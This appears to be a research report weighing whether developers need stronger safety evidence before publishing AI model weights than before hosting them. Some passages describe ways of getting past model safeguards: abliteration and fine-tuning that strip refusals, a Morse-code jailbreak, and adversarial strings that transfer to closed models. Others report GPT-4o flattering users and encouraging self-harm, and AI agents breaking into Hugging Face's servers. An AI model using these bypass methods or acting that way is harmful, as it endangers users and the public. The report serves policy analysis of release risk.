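# Irreversible AI releases and the cost of missing a dangerous capability

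## Hosted models, open weights and missed capabilities

The release of an AI model is irreversible when the developer cannot later end other people's access to it. In practice, that means releasing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its output for a given input. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and only lets people send requests to the model can still end access. Irreversibility matters because developers' tests for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, sometimes miss one. AI companies, researchers and governments disagree about whether a developer therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before it publishes weights than before it offers the same model from a server.

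### Weights, hosting and the forms between

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. The resulting model is a set of files holding billions of numbers. Copying the files costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and large enough hardware can run the model.

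A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control. People reach it through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and their weights stay on those servers. A model has open weights when the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of new examples. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that fine-tuning can alter a model's outputs with minimal cost and effort.

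People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code, so that outsiders can replicate or study how the developer built the model. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

Several arrangements lie between a public chatbot and a public download:

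- *Vetted partners.* The developer hosts the model but serves only organisations it has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, both make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, notes.
- *Cloud resale.* A cloud company runs the model on its own machines and sells access to its own customers. The developer's control now passes through a contract, but somebody can still switch the model off.
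- *Hosted fine-tuning.* Customers supply training examples and the host trains a variant for them, which stays on the host's servers.
- *Gated download.* The developer or a download site checks who is asking, or has them accept terms, and then hands over the files.

Developers can vet who downloads a model's weights, just as they can vet who uses a hosted model, but they cannot take the files back once a recipient has them. If one recipient shares the files publicly, the vetting no longer limits who can get the model. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) accepts that access is a spectrum but places the critical boundary where the weights become publicly available, because the developer's relation to its own model changes there.

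Models with open weights can also be hosted. The developer and any number of other companies may sell access to the same model. Each can close its own customers' accounts, but those customers can still download the weights and run the model themselves.

### What a host can do after release

The controls below are the ones that a host keeps and that publication weakens or removes.

| Control | What the host does | Once the weights are public |
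|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Scans requests and answers for signs of misuse | Gone: the model runs on machines the developer cannot see |
| Filter | Runs separate software that blocks dangerous requests or answers | The developer can supply a filter with the weights, and any user can switch it off |
| Rate-limit | Caps how many requests an account may send | Gone: the user's own hardware sets the limit |
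| Ban | Checks who customers are and closes abusers' accounts | Gone for every downloaded copy |
| Patch | Corrects or replaces the model for all users at once | The developer can publish a corrected version, which nobody has to install |
| Withdraw | Stops serving the model | Download sites can remove the files, but existing copies keep working |

Hosts do use these powers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic also suspended access to an entire model, Claude Fable 5, after the US government restricted who could use it, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

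*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If evaluators had found the same fault in it, OpenAI could only have published a corrected model and asked people to use it.

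So none of the six controls fully survives publication, though patching and withdrawal still have some effect. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from download sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but that a motivated person can still find a copy someone has stored or reposted. Licence terms also still formally apply after publication. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them. Özcan and colleagues cite this case as evidence that such terms can enforce little.

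One safeguard does travel with the files. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training sits in the weights themselves. But users can train it away again, or cut it out by a procedure called abliteration, which locates and removes the part of the model responsible for refusing. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", by CBS News' count. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, which leaves developers with the more modest aim of making the job onerous. (Hosted models are not immune. Users talk them out of their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. The host can at least watch for these and respond.)

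Publishing a model's weights also lets independent researchers study its internals, including people a host would never have employed. Some of them will find faults that the developer missed. Later sections cover how often this happens and how much it helps when nobody can force a repair on the existing copies.

### Capability evaluations and their two errors

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test, normally run before release, of how far a model could help someone do serious harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for building such tests, defines the capability being tested as the model's ability to move an adversary forward along a path to misuse. Whether harm actually follows also depends on what the user intends, where the model runs and what filters are in place, so the same capability can be tolerable in a well-run hosted model but alarming in one that users can download.

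Zhang distinguishes three main methods of testing models for weapons and cyber risks. Automated assessments give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the results. In expert red-teaming, specialists try by hand to get harmful help from the model. Human uplift trials compare how well two groups do at a relevant task, one with the model and the other with only ordinary resources such as the internet. All three methods depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's full abilities through prompting, tools or further training. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it.

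An evaluation can therefore go wrong in two directions. In a miss, or false negative, the testers fail to find a danger that exists. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. The testers had missed a way around the model's refusals rather than a capability, but the two are equivalent for the release decision, because users could get something from the system that its developer believed they could not.

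In a false alarm, testers report a danger that is not there. Suppose a model scores very well on a written virology exam, and its developer withholds it after concluding that it could guide a novice through growing a virus. If a later laboratory trial finds that novices do no better with the model than with a search engine, the developer has withheld a useful model unnecessarily. Filters can make the same error on a smaller scale. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's investigators tried to use advanced closed models for reverse engineering, but the guardrails misclassified their defensive work as an attack and blocked it. The investigators used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News.

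A missed capability here means a dangerous ability that testing before release did not find, and that a model either already has or could gain through modest further training. Further training is a greater concern with open weights. A host decides whether anyone may fine-tune its model and can inspect the examples they send. A developer that publishes weights can do neither, so it has to consider what other people could train the model to do. OpenAI tried to find this out for its gpt-oss models by training versions of them toward misuse, and reported that these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability.

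The evidential bar is how strong the evidence must be that a model lacks a capability before a company or regulator allows a given form of release. A standard set of tests that found no sign of the capability might be enough to meet a low bar. A high bar might be met only if outside specialists, with months of time and freedom to fine-tune the model, tried and failed to produce the capability. If the quality of the tests stays the same, raising the bar lets fewer dangerous models through but blocks more harmless ones. Better tests can reduce both errors, but they take time and money.

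Developers do not always require evaluations to rule out a dangerous capability before they release a model. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that even extensive evaluation had not let it confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic still released the model to the public in hosted form. The central question is whether a developer should have to meet a higher standard before publishing weights. The answer depends partly on how much harm would result from missing a dangerous capability and how much from reporting one that isn't there.

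### Irreversible release and irreversible harm

Arguments about open weights often conflate irreversible release with irreversible harm, though either can occur without the other. A release is irreversible if access to the model cannot be withdrawn, while harm is irreversible if nobody can undo the damage, even if access ends at once.

| | Repairable harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible release (hosted model)** | An update makes a chatbot flatter its users; the developer restores the old version | A chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, and the user dies before the developer notices the fault |
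| **Irreversible release (open weights)** | Spammers use a small published model to flood a forum with junk; moderators delete it | Offenders use modified open image models to make sexual abuse imagery of children |

The top row is based on the GPT-4o update. The same version of the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the same rollback ended both. The rollback repaired the problem for users who had only received bad advice. The death in the grid is hypothetical, but it would only take a vulnerable person acting on such encouragement in the days before the rollback, and the host could not reverse it. Similarly, a ban stops a would-be weapon maker from getting further answers but doesn't take back the answers they already have.

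The spam case in the bottom row is hypothetical, but the abuse imagery is real. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to the research that Casper and colleagues review. Both the images and the model weights circulate as copies, so removing them from one site leaves the other copies in place. The spam model can't be recalled either, but that matters very little because the people affected can clean up the spam. A great many published models are more like the spam generator than the image tools.

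Hosting therefore protects people only to the extent that the host notices misuse and acts before the worst of it has happened. Knowing that a release is permanent is also little help in judging its danger until someone specifies what the model can do.

A developer that hosts a model can publish the weights later, when it knows more, but it cannot take back published weights, since anyone may have kept a copy. A closed model can also become open against its developer's will, through theft or a leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

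### The dispute in late 2026

Open models trail the best closed ones by months. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the lag on cyber capabilities is four to seven months. A capability that first appears in a hosted model may therefore soon appear in one that anyone can download for free.

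Some researchers want more assurance before developers release a model's weights than before they host it. Özcan and colleagues say developers should release weights only with credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the model's risks. Bengio and colleagues call for additional testing of open models, beyond the methods developers use for closed ones, because outsiders can remove the protections by fine-tuning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026 that nobody can withdraw weights after release, but he proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed alike. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models carry extra risk, and he denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban.

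Much of the industry resists special restrictions on open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need capable models too and that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* counts 235 companies among the signatories. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

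Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release, in which a developer gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and revises its safeguards and plans before publishing the weights. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, took a step of this kind in 2026 by delaying the release of its GLM-5.3 model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk.

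## The case for stronger evidence before an irreversible release

Developers cannot take back published weights, and testers will miss some dangerous capabilities. Advocates of a higher standard of evidence for open-weight releases conclude that developers should be more confident in their test results before they give up the ability to act on later evidence. This conclusion holds only under certain assumptions about how quickly harm would occur and how much anyone would learn by waiting.

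### What the advocates ask for

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out this case early and in detail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, where "open-source" means open weights. They accepted that openness had until then brought large net benefits in most of software and AI, and they thought the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks, such as an attack that kills tens of thousands of people. But they wanted developers and governments to recognise that some later models would be too risky to open, "at least initially", though these might become safe to open as society grew more resilient and safety methods improved.

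Besides irreversibility, Seger and colleagues argue that good test results on a closed model may not hold once the weights are released. Users could remove the filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Anyone with roughly a graduate course in machine learning can fine-tune a released model, and with suitable data and hardware can strengthen a dangerous ability or add one. Seger and colleagues admit that nobody can observe the full range of a closed model's behaviour either, but publication widens that range in ways the developer cannot test beforehand. The developer's evidence is therefore weakest for an open release, where it cannot correct an error afterwards.

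Publishing one model's weights can also make other models easier to attack. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, to generate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were not public.

In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn that because nobody systematically tracks or evaluates open models in advance, people may realise that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. They describe each new open-weight model as "another uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless safeguards and standards improve, and they accept that some models may never qualify for any safe form of open release. They also fear that a single serious misuse could turn the public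 against openness.

Amodei is harder to class with the advocates. He published his July 2026 post on Anthropic's website after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic had not signed the industry letter defending open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business of selling access to hosted models.

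Amodei replied that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wrote that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would shield his company from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. Whether the weights are open is irrelevant to that fear, because the most dangerous model may be one a state trains in secret. To counter that threat, he wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a more advanced one.

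Open weights matter more for his other worry, that people will use AI in cyber or biological attacks. He thinks open models potentially carry a higher risk of this, partly because they are very difficult to guard or monitor. He also doubts the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that capable models may let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence takes years even in the best case. He still proposes the same mandatory testing for capable open and closed models, in every country including China. He mentions research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on modular training as one promising way to make open models safer.

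Tests can miss a capability, so developers still have to decide how much doubt to tolerate after testing. Two developers who get identical results from identical tests could have good reason to decide differently if one plans to host its model and the other plans to publish it. Amodei's proposal is compatible with a stricter pass mark for open weights, but he does not ask for one.

### Longer exposure

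Suppose that a model does have a missed capability. Let $h$ be the hazard, meaning the average number of catastrophes per year that people would cause with it while they have access. Let $T$ be the exposure window in years. If the hazard stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - e^{-hT}$$

When $hT$ is small, the chance is close to $hT$, so ten times the exposure brings nearly ten times the risk. When $hT$ is large, the chance is already near 1, so more time barely raises it.

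The table compares a host that finds and stops the misuse after 0.1 years (about five weeks) with an open model that stays dangerous for five years. Both durations are illustrations, since how long hosts really take would have to be measured.

| Hazard per year | Hosted, 0.1 years | Open, 5 years | Open risk as a multiple of hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 49 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 39% | 40 |
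| 1 | 9.5% | 99% | 10 |
| 20 | 86% | nearly 100% | 1.2 |

A hazard of 0.01 per year means one catastrophe per century of access, on average. The host has plenty of time to step in, so opening the model makes a catastrophe about 49 times more likely. At a hazard of 20 per year, the average wait for a catastrophe is 18 days. The host is usually too late, so being able to withdraw the model hardly helps.

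Multiples can mislead, though, because 49 times a tiny risk may still be small. In percentage points, withdrawal reduces the risk of catastrophe most when the hazard is about 0.8 a year. At that rate, a catastrophe takes fifteen months on average, which gives the host enough time to act, but one is almost certain over five years of open access.

The table uses the same hazard for both forms of release, which probably understates the difference between them. A model should be easier to misuse when people can strip out its safeguards and fine-tune it. If the hazard were 0.03 a year for an open release and 0.01 for a hosted one, the multiple would be about 140 rather than 49.

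However, the hazard of a published model can fall over time. Defenders fix vulnerable software, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders more strictly. Seger and colleagues expect this growing resilience to make some models safe to open later. Open weights stay available, so their exposure window ends only when such changes have blocked the misuse. If defence against an engineered virus takes as long as Amodei expects, five years may be a reasonable guess for that window.

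The hazard should measure how soon somebody obtains the help they need, which may be long before any attack. An attacker who gets complete instructions from a hosted model in the first week does not need the model in the sixth. If the help fits into a few conversations, the hazard could be high even if the attack takes a year to prepare. By contrast, ending access would interrupt a hacking campaign that needs the model for months. The exposure argument is therefore much stronger for some kinds of misuse than for others.

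### A lower tolerance for doubt

Developers do not know whether a model has a missed capability. After testing, they are left with some probability $p$ that it is dangerous. Suppose that releasing a safe model gains $B$ and releasing a dangerous one loses $L$ on average. Release is then worthwhile in expectation when

$$(1-p)B > pL, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

$L$ depends on the exposure figures. Suppose $B$ is 1 and a catastrophe does 20,000 times as much harm as a safe release does good. With a hazard of 0.01, a dangerous hosted model has a 0.1% chance of causing the catastrophe, so the average loss is 20. A dangerous open model has a 4.9% chance, so the average loss is about 975, rounded here to 1,000. The developer can therefore host the model if the probability that it is dangerous is below 1/21 (4.8%), but can open it only if that probability is below 1/1,001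 (0.1%).

Now suppose that careful testing leaves a 1% probability that the model is dangerous. Hosting it has an expected value of about +0.8, and publishing it about −9, so the same evidence supports hosting the model but rules out publishing it. This is the central claim of the case for a higher bar, and it holds even if most open models are safe. Lowering the probability of danger from 4.8% to 0.1% would probably take more than a somewhat longer run of the usual tests.

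If harm comes fast, however, opening the weights needs hardly any more evidence than hosting does. At a hazard of 20, the average losses are about 17,300 for the hosted model and 20,000 for the open one, so the thresholds are 0.006% and 0.005%. The developer should be almost certain that the model is safe before releasing it in either form. Amodei's demand for the same tests on both forms of release therefore makes good sense for anyone who worries mainly about fast harm.

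The threshold also depends on $B$, which could be larger for a safe open release than for a safe hosted one because open weights allow uses that hosting does not. But in the slow-harm example, the open release's $B$ would have to be 50 times as large for the two thresholds to be equal. The gap narrows more easily through $L$, which should include only the harm that a release adds and so is smaller if attackers already have a good substitute.

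### The value of waiting

In practice, a developer can hold the weights back, learn more and decide later, although the analysis so far has treated release as a single yes-or-no decision. Economists worked out the value of being able to wait by studying decisions about land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed projects that destroy something nobody can restore. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace every uncertain future benefit with its average and then compare the totals will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they have no particular aversion to risk. The averages leave out the chance to learn more and act on it, which is lost for the forest once the road is built.

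The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that could be cleared for farmland. Clearing it after a wait is worth 140, whatever the wait reveals. Keeping it is worth 320 in total if the forest turns out to be very valuable, perhaps for its genetic information, but only 60 if it turns out to be worth little. A planner who waits can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, while one who has already cleared it can't use the new information.

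Suppose, in a similar example with separate numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, opening it does 15 units of harm, whether that happens now or later. If it is safe, it provides 1 unit of benefit for each year it is open, over a two-year period.

| Decision | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | +2 | −15 | +0.3 |
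| Wait a year, learn the truth, open only if safe | +1 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Never open | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 0.9, three times as much as publishing the weights now, which is worth 0.3. Waiting gives up 0.9 in expected benefits from the first year but avoids an expected loss of 1.5. A developer that compares only opening now with never opening would mistakenly publish, since 0.3 is more than nothing. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the improvement over the best decision available without waiting. Here that improvement is 0.6.

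The option to wait and learn the truth also cuts the tolerable risk almost in half, even though the danger and the benefit stay the same. If the developer had to open now or never, opening would be worthwhile as long as the probability of danger was below 11.8%. When the developer can wait, opening immediately is best only if that probability is below 6.25%.

This doesn't rule out irreversible acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that an action's irreversibility does not mean nobody should take it. In the example, a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous is worth 1.15 if the developer opens it now and 0.95 if the developer waits, so publishing at once is better even with perfect information only a year away. Fisher and Hanemann also agree with the economist A. Myrick Freeman that quasi-option value comes out of the calculation once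 analysts properly include the choice to wait, and is not a separate benefit to estimate and add in.

Perfect information after one year is a lot to ask for. Suppose instead that the year exposes only a share $d$ of dangers, and that the developer opens the model if nothing has turned up. The expected value of waiting becomes

$$0.9 - 0.1(1-d)\times 15 = 1.5d - 0.6$$

This exceeds the 0.3 from opening now only if $d$ is greater than 0.6, so a year that would uncover half of all dangers is not worth the delay. If $d$ is below 0.4, a developer that has waited and found nothing would do better never to open the model.

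These calculations leave out what the developer earns by hosting the model while waiting to release it. If hosting brought in 0.3 over the year, after allowing for its risks, waiting would be the better choice once $d$ exceeded 0.4. So if hosting is reasonably safe, the case for waiting is stronger than these calculations suggest.

### What anyone learns in the meantime

The OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the uncertainty. People who want developers to wait therefore have to say where the information will come from.

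Watching for disasters is a poor source of evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence that open models are safe. It is some evidence, but the exposure formula shows how weak it can be. With a hazard of 0.01 a year, a dangerous model would go five years without a catastrophe 95% of the time, so five years without one should lower a 10% suspicion that the model is dangerous only to about 9.6%. With a hazard of 20 a year, a single month without a catastrophe would lower it to about 2%.

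The argument from exposure and the argument from waiting are therefore in some tension. Withdrawal reduces risk by the largest factor when the hazard is low. But at a hazard of 0.01, the chance that a catastrophe reveals the danger within a year is about 1%, far short of the 60% that the example requires. The hazard would have to be above 0.9 for catastrophes alone to reveal 60% of dangers in a year, and the hosted model would then probably do serious damage during the wait. Developers therefore need other kinds of evidence. They can look for failed attempts at misuse in their logs, pay specialists to search for the capability, or fine-tune the model toward misuse themselves.

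However, people may learn some things only by going ahead. Freeman made this objection to the theory of quasi-option value, and Miller and Lad (1984) arrived at it independently in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of oil off the California coast, where nobody can be sure that a structure under the seabed holds commercial quantities of oil until somebody drills an exploratory well. They agree that in such cases the need for information strengthens the argument for at least some development.

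But they think independent learning, in which the information comes from a separate research programme, is more common. When a forest's value is uncertain, for example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of its plants while the trees are still standing. *Quasi-option value* (1987), the version they published two years later, describes the finding that quasi-option value is positive as "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

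Developers seem able to learn some things about an AI model without releasing it, and others only through release. A developer can test its own model by training it toward misuse before anyone else has the weights. It can also give researchers and auditors more access than the public gets, which Seger and colleagues recommend as an alternative to open release. Learning that doesn't require release favours waiting. But a published model attracts far more people than a developer would hire, with their own hardware and odd ideas about what to try, and some of what they find might not have come to light otherwise.

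Even so, a discovery that people can make only after a model is published comes too late to change the decision to publish it. The drilling example is different because an oil company can drill one well and then stop. Such discoveries can help defenders prepare and can inform decisions about the next model. That counts in favour of openness, but it has to be weighed against a risk that the developer has already made permanent.

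How much development the learning requires also matters. Freeman assumed that any amount of development would supply the information. If that is right, it supports a small trial rather than a large project. A developer cannot publish a tenth of a model's weights to see what happens, but it can give access to a limited group or publish a smaller model built in the same way. Such a trial might not reveal the dangers of the full release, however. A smaller model, for example, may lack the ability that matters.

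The theory is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, and publishing weights closely resembles one. For decisions of degree, such as how much of a pollutant to allow, economists have found cases in which the prospect of learning more does not favour restraint. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggests that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but that it still fails if people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

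### Caution can be irreversible too

Waiting also causes losses that nobody can recover. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. If a company delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody gets that oil when they otherwise would have. Similarly, if an open model is released a year late, start-ups and teachers permanently lose a year of using it.

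The example above already counts the lost year, but it leaves out any damage that continues after the wait is over. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, found a tension of this kind in climate policy. A government may want to emit less today because the environmental damage could be permanent. It may also want to spend less on pollution controls, because it cannot recover the money if the equipment turns out to be unnecessary. Since the government is uncertain and may learn more later, it has a reason to hold back on both emissions and spending.

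Something similar could happen with model weights. While a developer waits, potential users may settle on a rival's model and stay there, and a research project that needed the weights may lose its funding or staff. If the expected loss from these effects were more than 0.6 in the example, releasing the weights at once would be the better choice, even if the year of waiting were certain to reveal the truth. The real figure may be above or below 0.6 depending on the model, and the general theory doesn't determine it.

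Sunstein does not conclude that irreversibility is an empty idea. He separates two meanings, and both are relevant to weights. One is the loss of flexibility. In Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he argues that regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For a model, the price of the option is whatever people forgo while the weights stay private. Like any option, it can be too expensive. (In climate policy, keeping options open may mean acting early to cut emissions. With weights it means holding back.)

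In its other sense, an irreversible loss is one that differs in kind from whatever people might gain in exchange. Sunstein gives the extinction of a species as an example. He argues that a single scale of value can misdescribe such losses, though he doesn't claim they are infinitely bad. Deaths in an engineered pandemic seem to be this sort of loss when the benefit is cheaper software. The threshold formula needs the deaths and the benefit in the same units, so choosing $L$ requires a contestable judgement. Sunstein does not think this sense of irreversibility dictates any particular policy.

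There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice, even for the environment, where the idea originated. The OECD chapter describes a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. They valued having another year to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. By contrast, a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of costs and benefits right.

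The invented figures for AI models show a pattern similar to the Costa Rican case. Multiplying the exposure by fifty lowered the tolerable probability of danger by a factor of nearly fifty, while the option to wait only about halved it. Other figures would give other ratios, but if the pattern is typical, a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights should give less weight to what it might learn in another year than to how much harm a missed capability could add over the following years and how much good the open model would do.

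## The case against a stricter standard for open weights

Opponents of a stricter standard argue that a published model usually adds little to what attackers can already do, and that keeping it private harms researchers, defenders and smaller companies more than advocates of caution acknowledge. Some doubt that any test could meet the stricter standard. In a less familiar argument, some accept that open weights may kill many people but still question whether anyone should campaign against them.

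### Only the added risk counts

A model's marginal risk is the risk that its release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a position paper by 25 researchers, argue that anyone who calls open models dangerous should measure this quantity. They propose six steps for each kind of misuse:

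1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that gets past those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences, perhaps with the help of open models.
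6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. They judged those six insufficient on their own to show added risk, but did not call them wrong. For example, an open model that gives accurate information about dangerous viruses may only repeat what is already on Wikipedia.

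Their two worked cases came out differently. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools such as Metasploit, a free program for testing whether a system can be broken into, and defenders could use AI to find and fix the same flaws first. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but fine-tuned open models made them easy for people with no skill, and good defences were hard to find. So the method does not always favour openness. Its results also go out of date. The low rating for cyberattacks dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools.

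The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already available. Zhang recounts that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. If those scores reflect what attackers could do, withholding gpt-oss would have denied them very little.

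When attackers have a substitute, a developer can need much less evidence that a model is safe. In the earlier slow-harm example, a dangerous open model did 1,000 units of harm on average, so a developer could publish only if the probability of danger was below 0.1%. If attackers could do 95% of that harm anyway with a substitute, the release adds only 50 units, and the threshold rises to about 2%. A model that still has a 1% chance of being dangerous after careful testing would then pass.

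However, the same substitute also reduces the harm that a hosted model adds from 20 units to 1, which raises the tolerable probability for hosting from 4.8% to 50%. Good substitutes are therefore a reason to relax the standard for both forms of release. The two standards still differ, but both may become so easy to meet that the difference no longer matters.

### How small increments add up

The best reply to the marginal-risk argument is that the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by no more than 0.1 percentage points over the models already available. After twenty such releases, the chance could be two points higher even though every developer obeyed the rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, calls this "risk creep". *Open Problems in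 Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise this way undetected.

Krueger makes the same complaint more bluntly in *marginal risk is bs*. A developer whose next model would add too much risk can reach the same level of risk in several smaller steps, each acceptable on its own. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, total risk rises by 10%. He compares the reasoning to that of a laboratory that excuses its careless handling of viruses because another laboratory is equally careless.

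Developers could instead compare every new model with a fixed point, such as the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use and recommends that they state it. But under a fixed baseline, the twentieth developer would be held responsible for two points of risk, even though withholding its model would remove only 0.1.

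Each comparison can be right for a different decision. A developer that wants to know what its release will change should look at the marginal risk. A regulator's rule covers all twenty releases, so its marginal effect is the whole two points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if developers also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

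Comparisons between models are also hard to get right. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company may overestimate a rival's model, perhaps because the rival exaggerated its results, and wrongly conclude that its own model adds nothing. Two models with somewhat different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, and that a comparison at release cannot show what later fine-tuning will add.

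Missed capabilities make the baseline even less reliable. Suppose a new open model scores the same as a hosted model, and testers conclude that publishing it adds no risk. If both models have a dangerous ability that the tests missed, that conclusion fails once somebody discovers the ability, because the host can withdraw its model but nobody can withdraw the open one. A comparison with a hosted model is therefore a poor justification for an irreversible release. If the baseline is itself an open model with the same hidden ability, the marginal-risk argument still holds, because attackers already have permanent access to that ability. For gpt-oss, then, the comparison with DeepSeek and Kimi is a stronger argument for release than the comparison with OpenAI's own closed model. But it still assumes that models with similar test scores have similar abilities, including ones nobody tested.

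Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that people have no prior understanding of. It also does not weigh benefits against risks or consider what is lost by not releasing a model.

### What people lose when weights stay private

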